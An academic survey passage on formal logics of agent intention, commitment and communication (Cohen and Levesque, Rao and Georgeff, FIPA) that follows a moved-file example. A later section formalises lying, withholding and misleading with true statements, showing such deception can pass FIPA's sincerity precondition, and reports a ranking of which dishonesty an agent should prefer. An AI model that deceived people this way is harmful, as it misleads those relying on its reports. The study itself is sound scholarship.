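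### Repairs

Creel, Menzel and Ioerger (2007) respond to all three objections. They distinguish weak from strong intention. An agent weakly intends φ if it has the persistent goal of having done something that brings φ about, whether or not it has a plan. It strongly intends φ if it also believes that a particular sequence of actions, which it is now starting, will bring φ about. The cafeteria agent can weakly intend to serve both drinks and form a strong intention once it decides which to pour.

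Creel and colleagues handle retries by requiring that an agent always intends an action for the sake of some outcome. If b's request timed out, b has not yet done "send the request and get a listing of the folder", so it can intend this again. If an agent repeats an action that succeeded, it must intend a different outcome each time. A lumberjack, for example, intends a deeper cut with each stroke, and someone who rings an alarm twice intends the second ring to warn whoever is in earshot at that moment. This is a little contrived, but people seldom repeat an action without expecting something new from it.

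For the Everest case, Creel and colleagues assume that agents do not put things off forever. An agent with a persistent goal that it will not come to regard as impossible must at some point form a strong intention, and so start on a plan that it thinks will work. The agent is guaranteed to succeed only if it is right about its plan. The assumption removes the absurd result, but it is a stipulation, and the definition of a goal does not explain why agents would satisfy it.

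The repair also has drawbacks. The philosopher Roderick Chisholm described a man who sets out to kill his uncle and becomes so agitated on the drive that he runs over a pedestrian, who happens to be the uncle. Cohen and Levesque's definition correctly implies that he did not do what he intended, but under the new definition the accident fulfils his weak intention. Creel and colleagues also concede that some of the side-effect problem remains, and that the theory avoids it "for the wrong reasons".

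Herzig and Longin (2004), in *C&L intention revisited*, work in a simpler logic without quantifiers, for which they give a complete set of axioms. They focus on the first step of the definition. As Meyer and colleagues report, their achievement goal is:

AGoal_b φ = Pref_b F B_b φ ∧ ¬B_b φ

The agent now aims to believe φ, and the only requirement is that it doesn't already believe φ. In the original version, b can aim to get f only if it is sure that it doesn't have f. With the change, b can also aim to get f if it has forgotten whether its cache has a copy.

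The revised definition makes the agent aim at belief because an agent can't drop a goal as achieved unless it believes it has achieved it. Suppose a general sends a message by courier and is sure he will never find out whether it arrived. Under the original definition, he can have the goal that it arrive, but he will be stuck with it forever. Under the revised definition, he can't have the goal at all. This seems to overcorrect. Agent a might leave b a note about the new folder without expecting ever to learn whether b read it, and it would be odd to deny that a wants b to read it.

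Herzig and Lorini derive persistence instead of writing it into the definition. When an event happens, the agent's new preferred histories are the continuations of the old ones in which that event happened. If b came to believe that it has f in all the old ones, it does so in all that remain, and the goal survives unless b already believes that it has f. The proof requires that the event happened in at least one of the histories b preferred. But in the moved-file example, b was certain that f was in folder 1, so none of those histories included its finding folder 1 empty. The logic then requires b to revise its beliefs but leaves open what becomes of its goals. So a can predict that b will persist through any event b had allowed for, but not whether b will keep its goal after finding the folder empty, which is when a most needs a prediction.

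Both groups also looked at the last step, in which the agent expects its own action to bring φ about. Sadek and Bretier had pointed out that b might reasonably intend to get f by asking a to send it. Herzig and Lorini replace this step with the condition that the agent believes φ won't come about through others alone, where "others" includes nature. Under this condition, the person eating breakfast no longer intends the sunrise, and b loses its intention to fetch f as soon as it believes that a will deliver it anyway. Creel and colleagues keep a similar theorem from the original theory, by which b cannot intend to achieve φ if it believes that someone else will achieve φ and that φ can be achieved only once.

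### Intention as an operator of its own

Rao and Georgeff instead make each world a tree, with a single past and a future that branches wherever the agent could do one thing or another. They use several trees to represent the agent's uncertainty about the facts. They compare this with a decision tree, whose chance nodes correspond to different worlds and whose decision nodes correspond to branches within a world. Two new operators describe the branches. "Optional F φ" means that φ eventually becomes true on at least one path from the present moment, and "inevitable F φ" means that it does so on every path.

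Besides the accessibility relation that leads to its belief worlds, b has one that leads to its goal worlds and one that leads to its intention worlds, and all three can change over time. A goal here is a chosen desire, and goals, unlike desires, may not conflict with each other. Goal_b φ is true when φ is true in all of b's goal worlds, and I_b φ is true when φ is true in all of its intention worlds. Belief obeys KD45, while goals and intentions need only be consistent and closed under implication.

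When b returns, it might have a single belief world, in which f is in folder 1 and three branches lead forward: b takes f from folder 1, b asks a to send f, or b does nothing. Its goal world is the same tree without the branch where b does nothing. Its intention world has only the branch where b takes f from folder 1. The formulas that come out true are:

- B_b optional F has: b believes that it can get f.
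- ¬B_b inevitable F has: b does not believe that it will get f whatever it does.
- I_b inevitable F has: b intends to get f.

A tree that keeps some of another tree's branches, with the facts unchanged, is a sub-world of it. Rao and Georgeff connect the three attitudes by two conditions:

- Every belief world has a goal world that is a sub-world of it.
- Every goal world has an intention world that is a sub-world of it.

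If every goal world has a path on which b gets f, then every belief world does too, because each belief world contains a goal world. So Goal_b α → B_b α. Likewise, each goal world contains an intention world, so I_b α → Goal_b α. Both implications hold only for formulas α about the existence of a path, such as "optional F has". "Inevitable F has" can be true in a goal world but false in the belief world that contains it, because the belief world can have other paths on which b never gets f.

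Under a further axiom, if b intends to do a basic action now, then b does it, although the action may fail. Rao and Georgeff distinguish failing from not trying, since a thief who fails to rob a bank leaves the world in a different state from one who never tried. With this axiom, a can infer from b's intention to open folder 1 that b will open it. But a still needs to know that b chose to open the folder instead of asking for the file, because b's beliefs and goals did not determine that choice. Meyer and colleagues think the axiom is too strict, because an agent may want to wait a little before acting.

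The dentist example is no longer a problem. Every belief world must contain a goal world, but there can be extra goal worlds that are not part of any belief world. The patient may have an extra goal world in which the filling doesn't hurt. Pain is then not true in all her goal worlds, so it isn't one of her goals, however firmly and permanently she believes that fillings hurt. A painless filling isn't her goal either, because her other goal worlds are sub-worlds of her belief worlds, where the filling hurts. It is odd to represent her goals with worlds she considers impossible, but doing so makes her present intentions independent of what the dentist does next week.

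Rao and Georgeff's logic may not let agent a infer enough about agent b's intentions. Singh's later chapter *Intentions* contrasts side effects with means. Bratman's example of a side effect is a bomber who intends to destroy a munitions plant and believes that this will blow up the school next door, but doesn't intend to blow up the school. But if an agent intends p and thinks it can bring p about only by way of q, it ought to intend q too. Suppose b believes that it will have f only if it has opened folder 1. A logic without a notion of cause expresses both relationships as "always, if p then q", so by blocking the inference to side effects, Rao and Georgeff's logic also blocks the inference to means. From b's intention to have f, a can't derive that b intends to open the folder. Cohen and Levesque's definition supports that inference when b's belief is lasting and its plan succeeds, but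 only because it treats opening the folder like a side effect.

The logic also inherits the problem of logical omniscience, so b intends every logical truth. Konolige and Pollack (1993), in *A Representationalist Theory of Intention*, replace the standard possible-worlds treatment of intention with a direct representation of the agent's cognitive state, which they argue gives a much simpler model.

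### Two opposite principles of realism

Both theories require agents to be realistic, meaning that they don't pursue what they believe to be impossible, but their axioms put belief on opposite sides of the implication. Cohen and Levesque's axiom is B_b φ → Pref_b φ, while Rao and Georgeff's is Goal_b α → B_b α.

Cohen and Levesque's logic and Rao and Georgeff's logic relate beliefs to goals differently because they model choice differently. In Cohen and Levesque's logic, each world is a single timeline, and an agent chooses by discarding whole worlds. Whatever is true in all its belief worlds is also true in the ones it keeps, so belief implies preference. In Rao and Georgeff's logic, each world is a tree, and an agent chooses by cutting off branches while still taking every belief world into account. Any path that remains was already there before the cutting, so goals imply beliefs. Sadek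 proposed a weaker principle for the linear-time logic.

The difference shows up when b is unsure whether someone has deleted f:

| Principle | Condition on worlds | Valid formula | Can b have the goal of getting f? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cohen and Levesque | every preferred world is a belief world | B_b φ → Pref_b φ | yes, by preferring the worlds where f still exists |
| Sadek | at least one preferred world is a belief world | B_b φ → ¬Pref_b ¬φ | yes |
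| Rao and Georgeff | every belief world has a goal world as a sub-world | Goal_b α → B_b α | no, because no path leads to f in the worlds where it is gone |

Rao and Georgeff's agent can only aim for something if it is sure that there is a way to get it. This condition is demanding, since people often look for things that may no longer exist. Cohen and Levesque's agent can have a goal without being sure that it can be achieved, but the last step of their definition requires the agent to expect success before it counts as intending. In the chapter *Intentions*, Singh rejects this requirement, agreeing with Bratman that one can intend something without believing that it will happen. The names for these principles are unhelpful, since the literature calls both the first and the third "strong realism".

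### Three kinds of commitment

Nothing so far determines how long Rao and Georgeff's agent keeps an intention. They leave this out of the meaning of "intends" and add it as a separate axiom, which can differ from one agent to another. Write J for I_b inevitable F has, b's intention to get f. The three axioms they consider are:

- Blind commitment: J → inevitable (J U B_b has)
- Single-minded commitment: J → inevitable (J U (B_b has ∨ ¬B_b optional F has))
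- Open-minded commitment: J → inevitable (J U (B_b has ∨ ¬Goal_b optional F has))

A blindly committed agent keeps an intention until it believes it has achieved the intended outcome. A single-minded agent also drops the intention when it no longer believes there is a way to achieve that outcome. An open-minded agent drops the intention when the outcome is no longer one of its goals.

If the user permanently deletes f and b sees this, a single-minded b stops looking. An open-minded b also stops, because it can't have a goal that it believes it can't achieve. If the user instead tells b that f is no longer needed, an open-minded b can drop the goal and stop, but a single-minded b will carry on. If b finds folder 1 empty and starts to suspect that f is gone, both kinds of b will give up, since doubt is enough to end the belief that f can be found. With Cohen and Levesque's persistent goal,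 b would keep looking despite this doubt, because it would have to be sure that it will never get f before giving up.

Blind commitment can require an agent to give up accurate beliefs to keep its intentions. By the compatibility conditions, an agent that intends to get f believes that there is a way to get it. So a blindly committed b would have to keep believing that it can get f even after seeing the deletion. Rao and Georgeff also assume that every intention ends at some point, and prove that a blindly committed agent will inevitably come to believe that it has succeeded. Such an agent is better understood as a limiting case than as one that a is likely to meet.

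The main advantage of this approach seems to be that it keeps commitment separate from the meaning of intention. Rao and Georgeff can describe Cohen and Levesque's two kinds of agent as special cases. The "fanatical" agent corresponds to a single-minded agent with true beliefs, and the agent that can drop a goal when the reason for it disappears corresponds to an open-minded agent with true beliefs. Singh's chapter *Intentions* likewise treats persistence as part of how agents update their intentions, not part of what intentions are. The drawback is that agent a can't work out from the logic alone which of the axioms is true of agent b, and would have to learn that by watching b or reading its code.

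### The Little Nell problem

In 1982, the artificial intelligence researcher Drew McDermott raised a puzzle about how an agent's confidence can interfere with its intentions. A girl called Little Nell is in mortal danger, and a rescuer intends to save her. He is confident in his plan, so he believes that she will be safe. But if she is going to be safe, he doesn't need to do anything, so he drops the intention and nobody saves her.

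The mistake is the rule that an agent may drop an intention once it believes that the goal will come about. Cohen and Levesque's definition doesn't contain this rule. Let safe mean that Nell is safe. The rescuer may drop his goal if he believes safe, or if he believes G ¬safe, that she will never be safe. He believes F safe, that she will be safe at some point, which the definition requires and which meets neither condition for dropping the goal. He also still believes that she isn't safe now, so the goal remains an achievement goal.

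It is harder to explain in the linear logic why the rule is wrong, because the rule is sensible in some cases. If a sheriff is about to free Nell, the rescuer may as well go home. But the rescuer believes F safe whether the sheriff will free her or he will do it himself. Telling these cases apart in linear time requires something extra, such as Herzig and Lorini's condition that others won't achieve the goal on their own.

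Branching time makes the distinction directly. The rescuer believes "optional F safe", because there is a path on which he saves her, but not "inevitable F safe", because on other paths he stays at home. Meyer and colleagues write the faulty reasoning in Rao and Georgeff's logic as the following formula, which is not valid:

I inevitable F safe → inevitable (I inevitable F safe U B optional F safe)

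If it were valid, an agent would lose an intention as soon as it saw a way to carry the intention out. Rao and Georgeff also prove that a single-minded agent will come to believe that it has succeeded if it does only what it intends and keeps its beliefs about the outcome as it acts. The rescuer can follow this proof himself, so he knows that his success depends on continuing to act.

With the sheriff on the way, the rescuer believes "inevitable F safe". A single-minded rescuer will still keep his intention until he believes that Nell is safe, because he would otherwise drop it only if he stopped believing that she can be saved. Likewise, if agent a promises to send the moved file f and agent b completely trusts that promise, a single-minded b will keep searching, while under Herzig and Lorini's definition b will stop.

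### Committing as an action

KARO, a logic developed by Meyer and others, treats committing as an action. An agent has an agenda of actions it is committed to, which it changes through two special actions, commit and uncommit. Meyer and colleagues define a goal as something that the agent desires, that isn't true yet, and that some sequence of its actions would achieve. An agent "possibly intends" to do α for φ if it knows that φ is one of its goals and that it has the ability and opportunity to achieve φ by doing α. It can commit to α only if it possibly intends α for some φ, and it can uncommit only if there is no longer any such φ. KARO therefore specifies when an agent may drop a plan, but not whether it will. The condition for dropping a plan depends on the agent's present state and not on an endless future, which Meyer and colleagues regard as an advantage for computation.

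In KARO, b cannot form the plan that a is trying to predict. An agent can know only what is true, and the file has moved, so b cannot know that opening folder 1 will get b the file. Without that knowledge, b cannot commit to opening the folder for that purpose. Describing agents that act on mistakes would require basing possible intentions on belief instead of knowledge.

### How hard an agent will try

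All of these accounts make an agent's commitment depend on what it believes, knows or wants, and none of them includes the burden of continuing. Singh (1991), in *Intentions, Commitments and Rationality*, gives the example of Joe, who intends to go to Mars but changes his mind when he realises that he doesn't want to go through the training. Joe hasn't been to Mars, doesn't believe that going is impossible, and still has his reason for going, which is to be in the history books. Under Cohen and Levesque's definition, he therefore has to keep his intention.

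Singh argues that intentions are pointless if an agent keeps them exactly as long as they are useful. The agent would have to work out at every moment whether each intention is still useful, and the reason for having intentions is to avoid that constant recalculation.

Singh proposes that commitment comes in degrees. When an agent adopts an intention, it sets a level of commitment equal to the benefit it expects, and doesn't reconsider until it has put in well over that amount of effort or has tried every easy and safe method it knows. Someone committed to being at the airport by six will try more than once to hail a taxi, and may then rent a car or ask a friend for a lift, but shouldn't hijack a bus. If getting f is worth about ten folder searches to b, then a should expect b to try folder 2 and several others before reconsidering.

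Singh concludes that a rational agent shouldn't be more committed to its means than to its ends. Rao and Georgeff, by contrast, are particularly interested in an agent that is open-minded about its ends but single-minded about its means. If the user cancels the request for f just as b is about to open folder 1, such an agent may open the folder anyway, whereas Singh's would not. In the chapter *Intentions*, Singh doubts that there is a purely qualitative answer to how long an agent should persist. If that is right, a can't use b's beliefs, goals and intentions alone to work out when b will stop looking for f. It also needs to estimate how much b values f and how much effort each search takes.

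## How can the logic describe what agents tell one another?

Agent a could ask b how badly it needs f instead of guessing, or it could end the search by sending b the new location. To predict what such a message will do, a has to describe messages in the same terms as beliefs and intentions. Speech act theory, which the philosophers J. L. Austin and John Searle developed, makes this possible by treating an utterance as an action. Someone who promises to return a book, for example, has done something that others may hold them to. Chopra and Singh (2012), in *Agent Communication*, separate the type of an utterance from its content. A speaker can inform someone that the door is open, request that it be open or promise that it will be, and the content is the same each time.

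If utterances are actions, an agent can plan them. As Wooldridge, Parsons and Payne (2013) recount, Phil Cohen and Raymond Perrault worked this out in 1979 by giving speech acts preconditions and effects, as planning programs did for physical actions such as moving a box. Suppose b wants a to send it the file, and let *send* mean that a does so. The preconditions of b's request are:

- B_b Can_a send: b believes that a can send the file.
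- B_b B_a Can_a send: b believes that a believes this too.
- B_b D_b send: b believes that it wants a to send the file.

The effect of b's message is B_a B_b D_b send, which means a comes to believe that b believes that b wants the file. It doesn't follow that a intends to send it. Wooldridge and colleagues note that a speaker generally can't force a hearer to adopt a mental state, so the effect covers only what a learns about b.

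### How the FIPA standard defines "inform"

The Foundation for Intelligent Physical Agents (FIPA), an association of companies and universities, turned this idea into a standard so that agents from different developers could exchange messages. FIPA (2002) defines 22 types of message, starting from four primitive ones: inform, request, confirm and disconfirm. The underlying logic resembles Cohen and Levesque's in that belief obeys KD45 and intention is a kind of persistent goal. It adds an operator, U, where U_b φ means that b is unsure about φ but thinks it more likely than not.

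When a informs b that φ, the definition is:

- Precondition: B_a φ ∧ ¬B_a(B_b φ ∨ B_b ¬φ ∨ U_b φ ∨ U_b ¬φ)
- Rational effect: B_b φ

The first half of the precondition requires a to be sincere. The second half requires that a not believe b already has an opinion about φ, even a tentative one. FIPA doesn't require a to find out what b thinks, but if a already believes that b believes φ, a can't rationally set out to make b believe it. The rational effect is a's reason for sending the message, but FIPA warns that a can't assume the message will achieve it.

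FIPA also gives a version of the precondition with infinitely many clauses. One is ¬B_a B_b ¬B_a φ, so a must not believe that b thinks a doesn't believe φ. This clause is sensible because a hearer who expects insincerity is unlikely to be convinced, but no program could check all the clauses one by one.

In the moved-file example, a can't use "inform" to tell b where the file is. It believes that b believes f is in folder 1, and therefore that b believes f is not in folder 2. The precondition rules out informing someone who believes the opposite. FIPA provides "disconfirm" for this case:

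- Precondition: B_a ¬φ ∧ B_a(U_b φ ∨ B_b φ)
- Rational effect: B_b ¬φ

If a disconfirms in1, b learns only that f isn't in folder 1, and a may need a second message to say where it is. Alternatively, a can disconfirm ¬in2, a double negative that gives b the location in one step. Agent a can't simply inform b that f is in folder 2, because a keeps track of b's beliefs. Oddly, an agent that didn't could send that message, since the precondition depends only on what the sender believes.

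FIPA adds two principles for the hearer. On receiving a message, b believes that the sender intends the message's rational effect and that the sender meets its preconditions. So if a disconfirms in1, b can conclude that a believes f is not in folder 1, that a wants b to believe this, and that a thought b was probably mistaken. Whether b then changes its mind depends on "the receiver's trust in the sincerity and reliability of the sender". In a footnote, FIPA acknowledges that an agent might have reasons to be insincere, such as protecting confidential information, but the standard doesn't cover these cases.

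### What takes b from hearing to believing

The calculus that Govindarajulu and Bringsjord use has one main rule for what a hearer learns from a message. Write S_ab φ for "a tells b that φ", leaving out the time:

From S_ab φ, infer B_b B_a φ.

This rule puts no condition on the speaker, and it stops short of B_b φ. With one more assumption, b can get the rest of the way:

1. S_ab in2. Given.
2. B_b B_a in2. From 1, by the rule.
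3. B_b(B_a in2 → in2). Assumption: b takes a to be right about where f is.
4. B_b in2. From 2 and 3, because b believes what follows from its beliefs.

Line 3 assumes competence, and the rule implicitly assumes sincerity in the step from line 1 to line 2. Without the rule, b could reach line 2 only by believing both that a has said in2 and that a says in2 only if it believes it (S_ab in2 → B_a in2).

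Both assumptions are beliefs that b can hold whether or not they are true of a, so b can be deceived by a liar it trusts and will not believe a reliable agent it distrusts. To predict that b will believe its message, a needs to believe that b makes both assumptions. For competence, this is B_a B_b(B_a in2 → in2), which is a's belief about b's belief about a's belief.

Competence has to be limited to certain topics, since otherwise b would treat a as infallible. Even with that limit, if b also assumes that a third agent, c, is competent, and a says that f is in folder 2 while c says that it's in folder 3, b will end up believing both. Line 4 already conflicts with b's old belief that f is in folder 1, and nothing in the derivation makes b give that belief up. b has the same revision problem when it opens folder 1 and finds it empty.

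The sincerity assumption is too strong in a different way, because the rule has no exceptions. Even if b has caught a lying ten times, it must still conclude that a believes its next statement. *Intentions and Information in Discourse* (Asher and Lascarides) uses rules that hold only by default, such as that someone who orders something normally wants it. When two defaults conflict and one is more specific, the more specific one wins. The same approach could work for statements. "If a says φ, a normally believes φ" would give way to "if a says φ about a file it is hiding, a normally doesn't believe φ". That seems closer to how b should reason, although someone has to write down the exceptions.

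*A logical model of Theory of Mind for virtual agents* (Belkaid and Sabouret, 2014) takes a different approach, in software that simulates job interviews. An agent believes φ to a degree equal to the share of its possible worlds in which φ is true. When someone asserts φ, the hearer comes to believe it with a strength that depends on how much it likes the speaker and on which of them dominates the other. This strength does not depend on what the speaker believes. Liking may realistically matter in an interview, but in a file store b would do better to rely on how often a has been right.

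### Telling the truth, lying and misleading

Now suppose that b has just come back online. Depending on whether a wants b to find f, it could do any of the following:

- Tell the truth: S_ab in2 ∧ B_a in2 ∧ I_a B_b in2
- Lie: S_ab in1 ∧ B_a ¬in1 ∧ I_a B_b in1
- Withhold information: ¬S_ab ¬in1 ∧ B_a ¬in1 ∧ I_a B_b in1

None of these formulas depends on where f really is. If the user has put f back in folder 1 and agent a hasn't noticed, the first is honest but mistaken, and the second is still a lie even though what a says is true.

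Agent a could also mislead b by saying something true. Suppose that after b went offline, a opened f in folder 1, and only later moved it. Let *opened* stand for this. If a tells b that it opened f in folder 1 while b was away, b will probably conclude that f is still there. Heidenreich (2016), in *The formal-logical characterisation of lies, deception, and associated notions*, reviews published definitions, and one by Sakama and colleagues fits this case. Applied to the file, it requires all of the following:

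- S_ab opened ∧ B_a opened ∧ I_a B_b opened: a says something that it believes and wants b to believe.
- B_a B_b(opened ∧ ¬B_b ¬in1 → in1): a believes that b will infer that f is in folder 1 unless b believes otherwise.
- B_a ¬B_b ¬in1: a believes that b doesn't believe otherwise.
- B_a ¬in1 ∧ I_a B_b in1: a believes that f is not in folder 1 and intends b to believe that it is.

The message also meets FIPA's precondition for "inform", because a believes *opened* and doesn't think b has any opinion about it. The lie fails that precondition. So an agent can satisfy FIPA's sincerity requirement and still deceive.

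A hearer could protect itself by believing only what a speaker literally says, but it would miss a lot of what the speaker conveys. Asher and Lascarides discuss the sentences "George Bush supports big business. He's sure to veto House Bill 1711." A reader who knows nothing about the bill, but knows that the writer wants to convince them of the veto, will infer that the bill is bad for big business, since otherwise the first sentence would be no reason to believe the second. Agent b reasons in much the same way when it asks itself why a would mention folder 1.

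### Where the definitions differ

Heidenreich compares the formal definitions with conditions that most philosophers accept. Under these conditions, a lie is a statement made to someone that the speaker believes is false and intends the hearer to believe, whether or not the hearer does. Only the definition by Sakama and colleagues, the formula for lying above, meets all these conditions. Caminada's requires only that the speaker says p and believes ¬p, so a joke would count as a lie.

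O'Neill's definition also consists of saying p and believing ¬p, but it comes with rules about communication which imply that the speaker intends the hearer to believe that the speaker believes p, which is I_a B_b B_a p instead of I_a B_b p. Heidenreich counts this as a fault, but it may not be one. In the earlier case, b only seems to be offline and is reading the log. If a finds this out and then says that f is in folder 1, it can't hope to change b's mind about the file, but it may want b to think that a has lost track of it. This looks like a lie, and O'Neill's definition includes it while the one by Sakama and colleagues does not. This kind of lie also needs less to succeed, because the rule from S_ab φ to B_b B_a φ is enough, whereas getting b to believe in1 also requires b to think a competent.

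Unlike lying, deception has to succeed, and it doesn't require words. One of Heidenreich's conditions is that the deceiver provides evidence that leads the victim to the false belief. None of the definitions in the review meets all of his conditions. Under O'Neill's definition, agent a deceives agent b if a believes p is false, a intends b to believe p, and b does believe p. Meggle adds that a must send a message that leads b to this belief. Jones and Firozabadi require a to make b believe that a has done something that counts, by some convention, as a sign that p. Sakama and Caminada list eight cases, in which a either says p or fails to deny it. Either way, a may make b believe p, let b go on believing p, make b stop disbelieving p, or keep b from starting to disbelieve p.

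The definitions give different results for ordinary behaviour. Suppose b returns still believing that f is in folder 1, and a intends b to keep believing this. In the first case, a says nothing. In the second, a says nothing but openly enters f under folder 1 in the store's index.

| Definition | Does a deceive b by silence? | Does a deceive b by the false entry? | Heidenreich's main objection |
|---|---|---|---|
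| O'Neill | yes | yes | requires no evidence |
| Meggle | no | no | covers only deception by message |
| Jones and Firozabadi | no | yes | requires no intention |
| Sakama and Caminada | yes | yes | requires no evidence |

O'Neill's definition gives a strange result here. Agent b already believed in1 because of what it saw before going offline, so a would count as deceiving b as soon as a formed the intention, before a had done or omitted anything. A definition of deception does seem to need some condition about a's influence on b. The case against Jones and Firozabadi is weaker, because philosophers disagree about whether deception has to be intentional, as Heidenreich acknowledges.

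Sakama and colleagues also consider which kind of dishonesty an agent should choose if it has to be dishonest. They prefer withholding information to lying, because a liar commits itself to something it believes false and then has to avoid contradicting itself. They rank "bullshit" between the two. They take this term from the philosopher Harry Frankfurt and use it for saying p while believing neither p nor ¬p, as agent a would if it named a folder without having looked. Misleading someone with a true statement avoids the burden of maintaining a false one, so an agent that followed this advice would have a reason to prefer it. It is also the only deceptive message here that FIPA's precondition allows.

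### Can anyone check whether an agent is sincere?

Suppose a informs b that f is in folder 1, and b finds the folder empty. Agent a has violated the FIPA standard only if it didn't believe what it said. It may have been relying on an old index. From the message and the empty folder alone, b can't tell whether a lied or made a mistake.

*Verifying that Agents Implement a Communication Language* (Wooldridge, 1999) defines conformance testing as determining whether a program respects the meaning of the messages it sends. In principle, this is ordinary program verification, with the sender's precondition as the specification, but nobody knows how to attribute FIPA-style beliefs and intentions to an arbitrary program. FIPA deliberately lets developers choose how to implement an agent's goals and intentions, which can be explicit entries in a data structure or implicit in the way an ordinary Java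 program runs. This freedom makes the standard easy to adopt but leaves an inspector with no specific structure to examine.

Singh (1999), in *A Social Semantics for Agent Communication Languages*, objects that defining messages in terms of beliefs and intentions doesn't suit most applications, because independent agents with different designs have no beliefs and intentions that others can determine in a uniform way. Wooldridge (2000), in *Semantic issues in the verification of agent communication languages*, calls for definitions that let an independent observer tell whether an agent conforms to them. Govindarajulu and Bringsjord, who need to know a system's intentions to judge whether it acts ethically, point out that asking the system means relying on its honesty.

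The objection seems right about standards, which are of little use if nobody can tell when someone breaks them. It is weaker against using these logics for prediction, because agent b can guess that a is sincere, act on the guess and revise it later, as people do with each other.

In the 1999 paper, Wooldridge keeps a mental term but defines it by the states of programs. A program's state is its current position in the code together with the contents of its memory. K_a φ, meaning that agent a knows φ, is true if φ holds in every state of the whole system in which a's own state is the same as it is now. An agent may inform another that φ only if it knows φ in this sense, and may ask whether φ only if it knows neither φ nor ¬φ. One can then derive a logical description of the system from its code and try to prove that every message meets its condition.

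In the moved-file example, a's memory records that f is in folder 2. If only a can move files, this record exists only when f is there, so a knows in2 and may say so. But if the user can also move files without a noticing, a can have the same record when f is somewhere else. Agent a then doesn't know in2, and it breaks the rule by saying so, even if f is in folder 2 and a is honest. The condition is therefore checkable but stricter than sincerity. *Model Checking for ACL Compliance Verification* (Huget and Wooldridge, 2004) applies model checking to the problem. Model checking automatically verifies whether a system with finitely many states meets a specification. This still requires access to a's program, which b's owner probably won't have if another company wrote a.

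The more radical reply defines messages by the public commitments they create. Chopra and Singh suggest that designers define their own message types in terms of commitments instead of using a fixed set, because a standard meaning seldom fits a particular application and developers add further meanings without documenting them. Fornara, Vigano and Colombetti (2004) keep a syntax compatible with FIPA's but define the messages by their effects on commitments. Their agents act within an "artificial institution", which specifies who may perform which actions, by what conventions and under what norms.

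On this approach, when a tells b that f is in folder 2, a becomes committed to b that this is true, written Com(a, b, in2). Anyone with access to the store can check by opening folder 2. If f isn't there, a has broken its commitment, whether it lied or was misinformed, and b doesn't have to find out which.

Promises show the difference even better. In FIPA's standard, "agree" amounts to informing someone that one intends to do something. If agent a agrees to send file f and changes its mind a minute later, it was sincere when it sent the message and has violated nothing. If the message had created a commitment to send f, a would be in breach until it sent the file or b released it. Commitments also allow useful repetition. Two agents may want to close a negotiation by restating what they have agreed, but FIPA's precondition forbids an agent from informing a hearer of something it believes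 the hearer already believes.

Commitments don't prevent every kind of deception. Agent a can still mislead b by saying that it opened f in folder 1, because this commits a only to having opened f there, which is true. b also learns less about a's mind from a commitment. From Com(a, b, in2), b can't derive B_a in2, let alone in2. To justify looking in folder 2, b has to believe that a usually keeps its commitments, or that a would lose more by breaking one than it could gain by sending b to the wrong folder.

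## How are proof systems for these logics built?

Many of the arguments so far have moved line by line from one belief to another, adding a principle whenever a step needed one. A proof system instead fixes the axioms and rules in advance. The same logic can have several proof systems, which differ mostly in how easily a program can find a proof.

### Axioms and two rules

The simplest kind of system to state is a list of axioms with very few rules. For belief with many agents, Birštunas (2010), in *Sequent Calculi with an Efficient Loop-Check for BDI Logics*, takes the tautologies of ordinary propositional logic, the axioms K, D, 4 and 5 for each agent, and two rules:

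- Modus ponens: from φ and φ → ψ, infer ψ.
- Necessitation: from φ, infer B_a φ, for any agent a.

No axiom mentions two agents at once. The system still has theorems about nested belief, because necessitation can put a's operator in front of a theorem about b. For example, if a believes that b believes f is in folder 1, then a also believes that b doesn't believe the opposite:

1. B_b in1 → ¬B_b ¬in1. Axiom D for b.
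2. B_a(B_b in1 → ¬B_b ¬in1). From 1, by necessitation.
3. B_a(B_b in1 → ¬B_b ¬in1) → (B_a B_b in1 → B_a ¬B_b ¬in1). Axiom K for a.
4. B_a B_b in1 → B_a ¬B_b ¬in1. From 2 and 3, by modus ponens.

Line 2 means that a believes b's beliefs are consistent. This needs no separate assumption. In this system every agent believes that every other agent obeys the axioms, which is a lot to take for granted if another company wrote b.

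Necessitation applies only to theorems. After the move, in2 is true but not a theorem. Applying the rule to it would give B_b in2, so b would believe f is in folder 2 without having seen the move. If a designer adds ¬(in1 ∧ in2) as an axiom, so that f is never in two folders at once, the rule does apply, and the axiom becomes common belief. Common belief is a reasonable assumption for how the file store works, but not for its current contents.

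Proofs of this kind are easy to check but hard to find. To reach line 4 by modus ponens, a program has to come up with line 2, and line 4 leaves infinitely many candidates.

### Searching for a countermodel

A tableau avoids the guessing by working backwards. It starts from the assumption that the formula is false at some world and adds only what that assumption forces. Here is the theorem again:

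1. At w0, B_a B_b in1 is true and B_a ¬B_b ¬in1 is false. Assumption.
2. Agent a has an arrow from w0 to a world w1 where B_b ¬in1 is true. From 1, by the truth condition for belief.
3. At w1, B_b in1 is true. From 1, by the same condition.
4. Agent b has an arrow from w1 to some world w2. By seriality.
5. At w2, in1 and ¬in1 are both true. From 2 and 3.

Line 5 is a contradiction, so the formula has no countermodel and is valid. An "or" may split the search into branches, and the formula is then valid only if every branch ends in a contradiction.

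Now consider B_a B_b in1 → B_a in1, according to which a shares any belief about the file that it attributes to b:

1. At w0, B_a B_b in1 is true and B_a in1 is false. Assumption.
2. Agent a has an arrow from w0 to a world w1 where in1 is false. From 1.
3. At w1, B_b in1 is true. From 1.
4. Agent b has an arrow from w1 to a world w2 where in1 is true. From 3, by seriality.
5. At w1, a has the same beliefs as at w0. By axioms 4 and 5.
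6. So a needs an arrow from w1 to a world where in1 is false and B_b in1 is true. w1 is such a world, so a loop will do.
7. Loops for both agents at w2 complete the model.

This time there is no contradiction. Worlds w1 and w2 with these arrows are the two-world model from the moved-file example, so the search has produced that model as a counterexample.

Reusing w1 in line 6 lets the search stop. Axioms 4 and 5 carry a's beliefs into each new world, where they could require another new world, and so on forever. But every formula in the search is part of the original formula, so there are only finitely many combinations of formulas, and an endless branch must eventually repeat one. The usual remedy is a loop-check, which compares each new step with all the earlier steps on its branch. According to Birštunas, this comparison takes most of the time in a proof search.

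### Sequents and the cut rule

A sequent calculus organises the same search as a proof. The sequent Γ ⇒ Δ means that if all the formulas in Γ are true, at least one formula in Δ is. Proofs start from sequents with the same formula on both sides. Negation moves a formula across the arrow, and one may always add formulas to either side. For belief, Birštunas uses a rule from Nide and Takata (2002), in *Deduction systems for BDI logics using sequent calculus*:

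From Γ, B_b Γ ⇒ φ, B_b φ, B_b Δ, infer B_b Γ ⇒ B_b φ, B_b Δ.

Here B_b Γ is the set Γ with B_b in front of each formula, and φ may be missing. The nested theorem now has this proof:

1. in1 ⇒ in1.
2. in1, ¬in1 ⇒. From 1. With nothing on the right, the formulas on the left can't all be true.
3. B_b in1, B_b ¬in1 ⇒. From 2, by the belief rule for b, with φ missing.
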